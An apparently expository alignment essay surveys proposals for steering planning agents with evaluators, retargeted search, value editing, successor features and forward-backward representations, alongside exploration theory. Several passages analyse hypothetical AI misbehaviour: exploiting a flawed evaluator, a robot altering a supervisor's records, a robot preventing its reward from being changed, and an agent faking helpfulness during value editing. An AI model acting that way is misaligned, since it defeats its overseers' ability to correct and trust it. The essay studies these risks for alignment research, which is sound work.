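Suppose the agent straps people into beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin, and they thank it deliriously. This scene could get the best possible rating on all five questions. The evaluator would have answered each question more or less correctly, so better image recognition wouldn't help and the designers would have to ask different questions.

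In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent discovers that films of happy people also earn high scores. It then edits the films and finds that certain visual textures raise the scores further. The evaluator scores these films incorrectly, and the critic can make similar errors when it estimates the long-term cost of a plan unlike any the agent has tried.

Byrnes rejects the defense that a position paper can't be expected to work out every detail. He compares the proposal to a plan to engineer a new intelligent species that gives only a few sentences to whether the species would care about people. He argues that the rest of such a project should stop until someone answers that question. He allows that a suitable cost function may be possible, since most human brains contain some mechanism that produces kindness, but he claims that nobody yet knows how to write one. *H-JEPA might be technically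 alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet these objections.

By 2026, researchers had built several parts of the design, including LeWorldModel's latent predictions, the frozen reward network in *JEPA-TTT*, and Sommer and Schilling's critic. The planners that use these parts try to match goal images or maximize task rewards, in tasks such as moving a cube to a target. These results show that parts of the design can work together on small tasks, but they provide no evidence that a fixed cost can make an agent care about people.

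### Pointing an existing search at a new target

A capable system may already represent what people want, in which case designers might not have to train an evaluator from scratch. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that agents which have learned about cooperation and fairness could need much less feedback to learn their users' intentions. John Wentworth takes this idea further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His proposal makes two assumptions. The trained system must contain concepts that correspond to human ones, and it must contain a general search process that can pursue different targets. Engineers would then

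1. find the system's internal representation of the target they want, such as what the user intends,
2. find the search process,
3. change the search process's input so that it pursues that representation.

This method avoids a mismatch between two networks' formats, because the target is already in the system's own format. If it worked, it would also ensure that the search pursued the chosen target, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Engineers would still have to choose the target. Wentworth expects "user intention" to be easier to find than "human values", and he thinks engineers would probably have to repeat the procedure while the system was still learning. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

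Critics in the discussion of Wentworth's essay doubt that trained systems contain a search that engineers can redirect so easily. Comparing every possible plan takes too much computation, so a practical system relies on shortcuts to decide which plans to consider. Those shortcuts may depend on the original goal. For example, the chess program Stockfish uses rules for recognising winning positions to guide its search. Those rules would be little use if its goal changed from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible.

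Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to propose fast routes, and only 1% of its proposals are also gentle on the parcel. Engineers then change the target for the final choice to favour gentleness. If the robot compares ten independent proposals, the chance that at least one is gentle is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, it has no gentle plan to select. With 1,000 proposals, it would almost certainly find one, but it would need 100 times as many rollouts.

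Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, a program can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. People also seem to redirect their planning easily. The same employee might find emergency housing, settle a complaint from the neighbours and ship books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth concedes that people mostly act on habit and that a person with a hard-wired target would behave quite unlike a normal human.

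The disagreement depends on how trained systems plan, which engineers could investigate. If a system's plans come mostly from specialised habits, changing its target will have less effect than Wentworth hopes. He notes that such a system might also be less dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires a general search.

### Attaching value to a learned concept

Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* applies to agents that have a world model and a separate value function, as Byrnes believes the human brain does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities comparable to a human's. The plan relies on the fact that people can come to value almost any concept. Someone who learns to love the moon will spend more time looking at it, may want to travel there, and will oppose any plan to destroy it, even though nobody has told them how to rate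 each of these things.

For an AGI, the concept might be "human flourishing". The procedure has four steps.

1. Engineers train the agent until its world model has learned the concept, for example from human language and video.
2. They record which parts of the network become active when someone in a video talks about human flourishing, then use other tests to check that these parts represent the idea and not merely the spoken words.
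3. They edit the value function so that this pattern of activity has a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
4. The agent then evaluates its plans by how strongly they involve the valued concept.

In a simple version, the value of a plan is a weighted average of the values of the concepts it involves,

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value of concept $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the plan. Suppose human flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. The thought of charging the battery has a value of 0 on its own. If the agent thinks of charging it in order to deliver medicine, and flourishing makes up 20% of that thought, the value is 2. The agent could therefore have a reason to charge its battery without an artificial sense of hunger.

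A real agent couldn't trace every routine action back to human flourishing. The plan therefore lets useful steps gradually acquire some value of their own while the old values fade. This makes the agent more practical, but it might come to pursue those steps at the expense of people. Its concept of human flourishing might also stop making sense in unfamiliar situations. For example, people who had radically altered their bodies or minds might no longer fit the concept, and the agent might try to prevent such changes.

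The timing is also difficult. The agent has to understand the concept before engineers can attach value to it, but it must not yet be able or inclined to resist the edit. Engineers would find "being helpful to my operators" harder to locate, though it might seem a better target. They would need to record the agent's activity while it was sincerely helpful, and an agent that was only pretending could behave the same way.

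Byrnes's plan makes better use of the world model's knowledge than LeCun's design does. It doesn't need a frozen network to recognise human joy from camera images, so some misreadings become less likely. But its standard depends on loose associations that no one has written down, and the plan doesn't settle how the agent will interpret that standard. Byrnes acknowledges this by calling the plan "mediocre" in its title. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still describes it as one of two sketchy types of plan for aligning AGI.

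*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more optimistic, calling the plan specific, practical and neglected. The "low taxes" in its title refer to the small extra burden of making a system safe. The paper also warns that promising but untested plans can become an excuse for developing more capable systems at full speed.

### Does the design reward fooling the evaluator?

Some critics think it is a mistake to build a planner that searches for the highest score, even if the evaluator is very good. Suppose designers want an AI system to make diamonds, and train it to find plans that an evaluator predicts will produce many of them. The critics argue that the system's goal is then to get high evaluations, and that diamonds matter to this goal only as long as making them is the easiest way to score well. They think this would be true even if the score were the rating Albert Einstein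 would give after long thought, because the planner would still be looking for a plan that Einstein would overrate.

The critics compare two schoolchildren. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about his mother judging that he works hard. They behave alike as long as the mother judges correctly, but only the second has a reason to mislead her. The first child may still evaluate his plans, for example by noticing that sitting with his friends will distract him. He uses the evaluation to choose between a few options and doesn't search every possible plan for the one that would feel most like hard work.

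How far this objection applies depends on what the planner maximises. Suppose the warehouse robot considers plan T, which is to carry out plan B and then alter the supervisor's records to show a clean delivery. A planner could score T in two ways.

| What the planner maximises | Score of plan T |
|---|---|
| The present rule, $p - 5d$, applied to the predicted outcome | −4.5 |
| The score that the supervisor's records will later show | 1 |

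Only the planner that maximises the recorded score has a reason to tamper with the records. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* similarly argues that agents have no incentive to change their reward model if they evaluate future outcomes with the current one. Byrnes's plan relies on similar reasoning. An agent that values human flourishing would give a low score to a plan to deceive itself about human flourishing, because it evaluates that plan with its present values.

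This answers the concern about tampering, but a planner that uses the present rule can still exploit errors in its evaluator, as agents did in the experiments with frozen reward models. The evaluator is hard to fool when it only chooses between a few fixed actions, but it will encounter much stranger cases if it has to judge every plan a system could describe in three paragraphs.

Defenders of evaluators reply that some form of search is unavoidable. An agent facing a new task, with no expert to imitate and no chance to practise, has to compare imagined outcomes by some standard. Go programs do this successfully because the rules define winning exactly. Defenders therefore see exploitation as a form of overfitting, in which a system fits the errors in its data. They expect the usual remedies to help, such as making the planner cautious where scores are uncertain.

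Such caution doesn't help when the evaluator confidently applies a wrong standard, such as one that rates the drugged patients highly. The critics suggest considering fewer plans and choosing them more carefully, but this depends on a trustworthy source of plans, as quantilisation does.

### Can the evaluator keep pace?

Suppose people and their evaluator can reliably judge plans that last up to a day. Later, the planner can plan years ahead, and it proposes something that looks good for a week but ends badly. The evaluator approves it because it has never judged such a long plan. Nobody can safely collect examples of the most dangerous plans by carrying them out, so it isn't obvious how the evaluator would learn to recognise them.

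A common reply is that if the planner can generalise to longer plans, the evaluator may be able to as well. The planner hasn't carried out plans lasting years either. It may have learned to apply short-term predictions repeatedly, or to reason from general principles. If the evaluator learned from the same data, it could use the same methods to predict a plan's consequences. If both are outputs of one network, the skills that training develops for planning can also be used for evaluation.

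Sceptics answer that a planner can gain abilities outside its original network, for example by using a calculator or keeping notes on the internet. In the proposed arrangement, the evaluator would also see the results of these tools, and could give a low score to tool use that seemed risky. But the evaluator might not use all the information it has. The planning part of the network might rely on a fact that the evaluating part leaves out of its answers, because training rewarded the two parts for different things.

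This defence of evaluators depends on a form of joint training. An evaluator that shares the planner's data and network has a good chance of improving along with it. A separately trained, frozen evaluator cannot improve, however accurate it was at the start. But sharing a network also makes the evaluator less useful as an independent check. Designers could use a shared evaluator to score plans and a separately trained one to audit a sample of them, though the auditor would have to be capable enough to understand the plans.

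*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modeling as a way to improve people's judgement in stages. Suppose an agent writes a fantasy novel that is too long for its supervisor to read. Other agents can summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the supervisor uses their reports to judge the book. Each task is simpler than writing a novel, so people can train these assistants first. The assistants then help to train a more capable agent, which can assist with harder tasks.

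The method requires someone to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the writer can copy one without losing any reward. One agent could propose a division and another could look for omissions, though both might miss the same one. It is also unclear whether errors grow from stage to stage. If each stage preserved 95% of the correct judgements and nothing corrected the rest, only about 77% would remain after five stages. Several assistants checking one another could slow or reverse this decline if their mistakes were different enough.

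## Can a capable agent's goals be separated from its competence, and at what cost?

Designers can steer a planner with a separate evaluator only if the planner stays competent when its goal changes. People discussing this often appeal to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and Stuart Armstrong defended at greater length. But it is easy to confuse three different claims about goals.

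- *Possibility*: for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it could exist. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- *Replaceability*: engineers can give a particular agent a new goal while it is running, and it remains competent.
- *Cheapness*: an agent with a replaceable goal costs little more to build and run than an agent made for one goal.

The possibility claim doesn't imply the other two. Suppose engineers trained a million policy networks, each for a different reward and each mapping camera images straight to actions. Every one of those goals would have a capable agent, but none of the agents would contain a reward that anyone could replace. The implication does hold in the other direction, since a single planner that accepted any goal would show that agents with any goal are possible. Armstrong uses this to defend the thesis, arguing that anyone who denies it also has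 to deny that people can build general-purpose planners.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the claim, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In its example, aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip, and people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the weak form, some possible agent therefore makes paperclips without being paid. According to the strong form, such an agent also needn't be inefficient or defective, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

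Even the strong form doesn't establish how hard it would be to replace an agent's goal. It concerns an agent built to make paperclips from the start, which could be very efficient at that and useless for anything else. The article also notes that the thesis doesn't cover every design. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only pursue goals defined on its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

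One argument for the thesis even suggests that goals may be harder to replace in more capable agents. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now. Similarly, suppose a warehouse robot with the reward $p$ expects to complete ten deliveries today if nobody interferes, but only eight if its designers switch its reward to $p - 5d$ and it has to drive carefully. Under its present reward, the robot would gain two deliveries by preventing the switch.

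The possibility claim also leaves open which goals real systems will have. Most developers want systems that serve people, so capable systems could mostly have that goal even if every other combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Intelligence and motivation could therefore be correlated in practice, although many readers take Bostrom's description of them as orthogonal axes on a graph to mean that they are uncorrelated.

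### Why flexibility might be expensive

Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that someone could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one agent can switch between arbitrary goals. A planner with a separate world model and reward model comes closest to the runtime version. Millidge argues that engineers seldom build agents this way because agents can be much more efficient without that flexibility.

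Engineers can save computation by storing the results of planning in a policy or a value function, though these become outdated when the reward changes. They can save more by training the world model only on what affects the current reward. An agent ready for every possible goal would have to learn everything without exploiting any regularities in its task, which Millidge thinks would take a prohibitive amount of resources. He therefore expects real systems to fall at different points between full flexibility and full specialisation. If flexibility takes very large resources, we may end up with many specialised systems instead of a few general ones.

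Commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis was only about what is possible. One of them had been confused by the essay until he reached a footnote that distinguished design from runtime. Millidge called this a "fair point", moved the distinction into the main text and suggested that the property he meant might be called "well factoredness". Another name is *orthogonalisability*, meaning that an agent's goals can be separated from its competence and replaced without making the agent less competent.

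The objection shows that Millidge misnamed his target, but it doesn't weaken his argument about how much effort it takes to separate goals from competence. He supports that argument with the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. This support is weak because people would only want to give an agent a tiny and fairly orderly part of all possible goals. Another commenter suggested that large models trained on broad data can pursue any goal that people would plausibly have, because the training data covers such goals. If so, redirecting these models to an ordinary goal could take little effort, even if preparing them for an alien one would take a lot.

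### How much experience an unknown goal requires

Researchers who study exploration have calculated part of what this separation requires. They usually consider an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which an agent acts for episodes of $H$ steps, and ask how many episodes it needs before it can find a policy whose total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent that explores before it has any reward.

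1. For each state in turn, the agent pretends that only reaching that state earns a reward, and learns policies that get there.
2. It picks among these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It estimates from the records how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. When a reward function arrives, a planner uses these estimates to compute a policy without any new experience.

The agent can ignore states that it has almost no chance of reaching. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million attempts, that state hardly affects the total reward.

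This method works for any number of reward functions, including ones that an adversary designs. The number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to $S^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions, whereas learning for one known reward takes a number proportional to $SA$. Both numbers also depend on the length of the episodes and the accuracy required. With 1,000 states, being ready for any reward takes about 1,000 times as much experience as learning for one. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the hardest environments.

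The extra factor of $S$ comes from the averages that a planner has to compute. As with value equivalence, serving every reward requires the right average for every function that assigns values to the states. Suppose an engineer wants $M$ such averages to be within 0.1 of the truth, all at once and with 95% confidence, for functions with values between 0 and 1. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of samples for each state and action:

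$$n = \frac{\ln(40M)}{0.02}$$

| Functions to average correctly | Sufficient samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 185 |
| 1,000 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 |
| $2^{1000}$ | about 34,800 |

The last row covers every way of assigning 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 states, which is enough to get every other function between 0 and 1 right. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, and the logarithm of $2^{1000}$ is about 693, the same order as $S$. In this example, a thousand goals therefore require about three times as many samples as one goal, and all possible goals almost 190 times as many.

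The same pattern holds for complete environments. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) shows that preparing for $N$ tasks takes experience of order $SA\log N$. The agent explores without rewards by favouring actions it has seldom tried. For a modest number of tasks, its guarantee matches, in the leading terms, that of a similar algorithm that learns one task with the reward available from the start.

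When the agent knows the rewards while it explores, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on exploration that scales with $SA\log M$ and has a better dependence on episode length. They also show that the amount of exploration that any algorithm needs grows with the smaller of $\log M$ and $S$. With 1,000 states, the natural logarithm of $M$ stays below $S$ until there are about $10^{434}$ reward functions.

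These savings depend on designers choosing the rewards independently of the data. An adversary who had seen the data could reward exactly the transitions the agent estimated badly. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) show that for a moderate number of fixed rewards, the agent can explore without seeing them and still needs only experience of order $SA$. For arbitrary rewards, including adversarial ones, it needs experience of order $S^2A$.

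Their lower sample bound takes effect only at very high accuracy, because it includes an additional start-up term, which Chen and Zhang list as order $S^4A^4H^6/\varepsilon$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this term exceeds the main term unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-15}$. Chen and Zhang's method has no such term, but it requires the rewards in advance.

Uncertain rewards can also remove the upper limit on how much experience the agent needs. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the agent never receives an exact reward function, only noisy examples of each reward on the transitions it recorded, and the experience it needs keeps growing with the number of tasks. This setting is closer to the warehouse, where the designers have to learn what counts as damage from people's judgements.

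These results assume finitely many states that the agent can tell apart, and they describe the hardest environments of each size. A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, but its network can treat similar images alike, so we can't simply use the number of images as $S$. Real tasks can also be much easier than the hardest ones. For example, Plan2Explore explored without rewards and almost matched an agent that had them throughout. The bounds also leave out the memory and computation that a flexible agent needs.

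### Successor features

An agent can also store its predictions in a form that fits many rewards, which avoids some of the trouble with stale value functions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, with weights $w$:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

For the warehouse robot, $\phi$ could contain progress and damage, and $w = (1, -5)$ would give $p - 5d$. The agent learns $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the total discounted amount of each feature it should expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can be moved outside the sum, which gives

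$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward. Changing the reward only requires a new $w$. Suppose the robot has stored these totals for two policies.

| Policy | Expected progress | Expected damage | Value with $w = (1, -0.5)$ | Value with $w = (1, -5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the weight on damage is low, the robot drives fast. When the designers raise it to 5, the values change at once and the robot drives carefully, without learning anything new. Barreto and colleagues compare this to the way an animal wants food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty.

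The new values are correct, but only for policies the robot has already learned. A third policy with progress of 1.0 and damage of 0.02 would be worth 0.9 under the new weights, but the robot may not have learned it. To go beyond the stored policies, Barreto and colleagues let the agent choose, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The robot could then drive fast in open aisles and carefully around corners. They prove that the combined policy is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best stored one, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. With an error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is at most 0.2 worse. The guarantee does not limit how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the new reward.

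Successor features can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. If those features are progress and damage, and the designers later care about noise, no choice of weights will capture it. They could have included noise, or even the new reward itself, as a feature, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

### Turning a reward into a task vector

Forward-backward representations remove the need to choose features by hand. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, $F$ and $B$, together with a family of policies $\pi_z$. The vector $z$, called the task vector, selects a policy from the family. Training makes the product of the two networks approximate how often a policy will visit each situation:

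$$M^{\pi_z}(s_0,a_0,s,a) \approx F(s_0,a_0,z)^\top B(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$$

Here $M^{\pi_z}$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$ and action $a$ after starting from $s_0$ and $a_0$, and $\rho$ is how common that pair is in the training data. When a reward arrives, the agent computes

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\,r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\,]$$

by averaging over recorded situations. Multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and adding them up then gives $Q(s_0,a_0) = F(s_0,a_0,z_r)^\top z_r$, and the agent picks the action with the highest $Q$. It doesn't have to search or train again.

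For example, suppose the data contains three equally common situations: a delivery with $B = (1, 0)$, an accident with $B = (0, 1)$ and standing still with $B = (0, 0)$. Rewards of 1, −5 and 0 give $z_r = (1/3, -5/3)$, which is proportional to the weights in $p - 5d$.

If $F$ and $B$ were exact, this procedure would find the best policy for any bounded reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats the method as more expressive in theory than one with preset features. In practice, the vectors have to be short. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) that exact representations need at least $S \times A$ dimensions, which is 10,000 for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Touati and Ollivier's experiments used about 100 dimensions for navigation. Zheng and colleagues show that with too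 few dimensions, the predicted values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards.

A short vector carries no information about any reward that is uncorrelated with $B$. Suppose $B$ assigns the same vector to the left and right aisles, which the robot visited equally often. If the designers give a reward of 1 for using the left aisle and −1 for using the right, the two contributions cancel and $z_r$ is zero, so the agent cannot distinguish this reward from no reward at all. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the guarantee to rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features, and notes that the quality of those features depends on the number of dimensions and the coverage of the data.

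Other goals aren't sums of rewards. For example, the designers might want the robot to use both aisles equally often to spread the wear on the floor. For any ordinary reward, some policy without random choices is optimal, so no reward requires the robot to choose at random. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss the best policy for goals like this, even with exact representations.

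### How well replaceable goals work in practice

Forward-backward agents have progressed from mazes to walking robots. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that methods of this kind work well in simple environments but struggle with complex bodies, because undirected exploration seldom produces useful movements. The paper's method guides training with behaviour recordings that have no reward labels. The resulting simulated humanoid could follow motions, reach goals and maximise new rewards without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applied this approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, using a single policy that accepts motions, goals or rewards as prompts.

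Training makes both robots better at some goals than others. The first system's recordings favour certain kinds of movement, and *BFM-Zero* adds hand-designed rewards during training. Even the basic method trains its policies on a stream of random task vectors, so the agent becomes flexible by practising many goals. A robot trained this way may switch easily between goals like those it practised but fail at an unusual one.

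The method is also hard to train because the representations and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by learning representations for one fixed policy, then improving on that policy once for each new reward. This simpler version isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, even in theory, but it performed 24% better on average than the original in ten control domains. Unstable training apparently hurt the original method more than its stronger guarantee helped.

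Some failures occur when the agent converts the reward into a task vector. Many systems choose the vector whose reconstructed rewards have the smallest total squared error. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recorded states are in aisles and 10 are at the loading dock, where the robot earns its reward. A reconstruction that is exact in the aisles but off by 0.9 at the dock has a total squared error of $10 \times 0.81 = 8.1$. One that is exact at the dock but off by 0.1 in the aisles has an error of $990 \times 0.01 = 9.9$. The method therefore selects the first, even though its reward is badly wrong at the dock, which is the robot's goal.

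Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the usual vector and adjust it so that high-reward states score clearly above low-reward ones. They prove that the reward an agent loses is at most

$$\|\Delta M\|_1 \cdot \|\Delta r\|_\infty$$

where $\Delta r$ is the error in the reconstructed rewards and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the states the agent visits and those the best policy would visit. A wrong reconstruction therefore does no harm if it leads to the right behaviour. Tu and colleagues rely on the observation that preserving the ranking of rewards usually preserves behaviour, which they don't claim to prove.

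Changing only the task vector, with all the networks frozen, improved results on 18 of 20 simulated control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with dense rewards, meaning rewards that vary across most states. In one maze task, a forward-backward agent's success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.8%, though in another it fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. The agents could already behave better than their original results suggested, so a poor result after a swap may come from how the goal was converted into a task vector rather than from a lack of competence.

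*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports very low errors in reconstructing the rewards of standard test tasks from frozen features. This suggests that about 100 dimensions can represent the rewards researchers usually test, such as those for walking or running. But the average error can be low even when the error is large in the few states that matter, as in the loading dock example. Standard tasks are also a poor sample of the goals someone might want later.

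### Rats that suddenly want salt

Animals sometimes seem to change goals without relearning. In a 2013 experiment, the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that an intensely salty solution would follow the appearance of a lever. The rats disliked the solution and kept away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever appeared again, the rats approached it at once, before they had tasted salt in their new state.

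If the rats had stored only the lever's old value, they would have kept avoiding it until they tasted the salt again. A model-based agent that acts on a stored policy would fail in the same way.

One explanation is that a rat's brain works like a planner with access to the true reward function. The lever brings the taste of salt to mind, and an innate mechanism evaluates that taste according to the body's current needs. An artificial planner usually has to rely on a learned reward model instead. A model trained on the rats' past experience would have had data only on unpleasant encounters with the salt solution. It might still have predicted the salt's new value correctly by analogy with hunger or thirst, but its data about salt would not have supported that prediction.

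Successor features could explain the behavior without planning. The rat could have stored the prediction that the lever leads to saltiness, while an innate mechanism changes the weight on saltiness from negative to positive when the body is short of salt. Or a salt shortage might directly make anything associated with salt attractive, through a narrower mechanism that has no counterpart for other goals. The rats' approach to the lever fits all three accounts.

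The rats' goal also may not have changed. If the innate rule is that salt is good when the body lacks it and bad otherwise, the rule stayed the same and only its input changed. Similarly, a robot whose reward depends on its battery level would change its behavior as the battery drained, without anyone replacing its reward. Evolution had also prepared rats for salt shortages, whereas designers may give a warehouse robot a goal that nothing in its training prepared it for. The experiment is good evidence that an animal can act on a changed value without relearning, but weak evidence that it could pursue an arbitrary new goal.

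### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A competent agent may contain a world model even if it has no separate one to inspect. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can achieve many different goals. The agent in the proof is a policy that takes a goal and the history of events as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

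A choice between goals can reveal what such an agent has learned. Suppose engineers ask the warehouse robot to make 50 fast turns and achieve either of two results, boxes falling on at most $k$ turns or on more than $k$. If the two results require different first actions, the robot's first action shows which one it is pursuing, and a competent robot pursues the likelier one. The engineers can repeat the test with different values of $k$ to find where the choice switches. If it switches at about 10, boxes fall on about 20% of fast turns.

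Richens and colleagues prove that someone with access only to the policy can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent, goals with 51 steps and an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.14. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, while an agent that only ever has to reach a state in the next step doesn't need a model. In the paper's experiment, the agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered an accurate model.

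The theorem starts with an agent that already accepts many goals as input, so it assumes that the goals can be replaced and doesn't show that they can be separated from the agent's competence. It doesn't apply to a network trained only to deliver parcels. It also doesn't show how an agent's network stores what it knows. Engineers can work out the probability of falling boxes from the robot's choices without finding any part of the network that represents it, let alone one they could connect to a new reward model.

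But the result suggests a way around that problem. Engineers could extract a world model from the policy and give it a new planner and reward model, without changing the original network or its goals. Richens and colleagues propose using extracted models to check an agent's plans, which would also give an evaluator information independent of the agent's own reports. So far, the proof covers only environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities.

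### Beliefs and values in one number

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor denies that agents divide cleanly into beliefs and values. An ordinary value function shows how the two can mix. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned a value of −1 for entering a certain aisle. The robot might have a 20% chance of causing damage of 1 there, with damage weighted by 5, or the aisle might always cause a delay with a penalty of 1. The first explanation combines a belief about accidents with a judgement about how bad they are, and nobody can tell from the stored number which explanation applies.

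If the designers raise the weight on damage from 5 to 20, the correct value falls to −4 in the first case but remains −1 in the second. An engineer with only the old value can't tell which correction to make, and a policy network that avoids the aisle contains even less information. To replace the goal, the engineer would need the agent to predict the accidents and delays again.

Successor features show that this mixture depends partly on how the agent is designed. A robot that stored the aisle's expected damage of 0.2 separately from any delay could compute the new value immediately. But someone would still have to decide what counts as damage. Learning more about the world can also make a goal ambiguous, as in de Blanc's corridor example, even in an agent built to keep beliefs and values separate.

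Engineers can measure how far an agent mixes beliefs and values by replacing its goal, training a copy fully on the new reward, and comparing how much of that reward each earns. The gap will depend on the goal they choose. A robot that keeps separate totals for progress and damage may lose almost nothing when the weight on damage changes, but fail completely when asked to be quiet.
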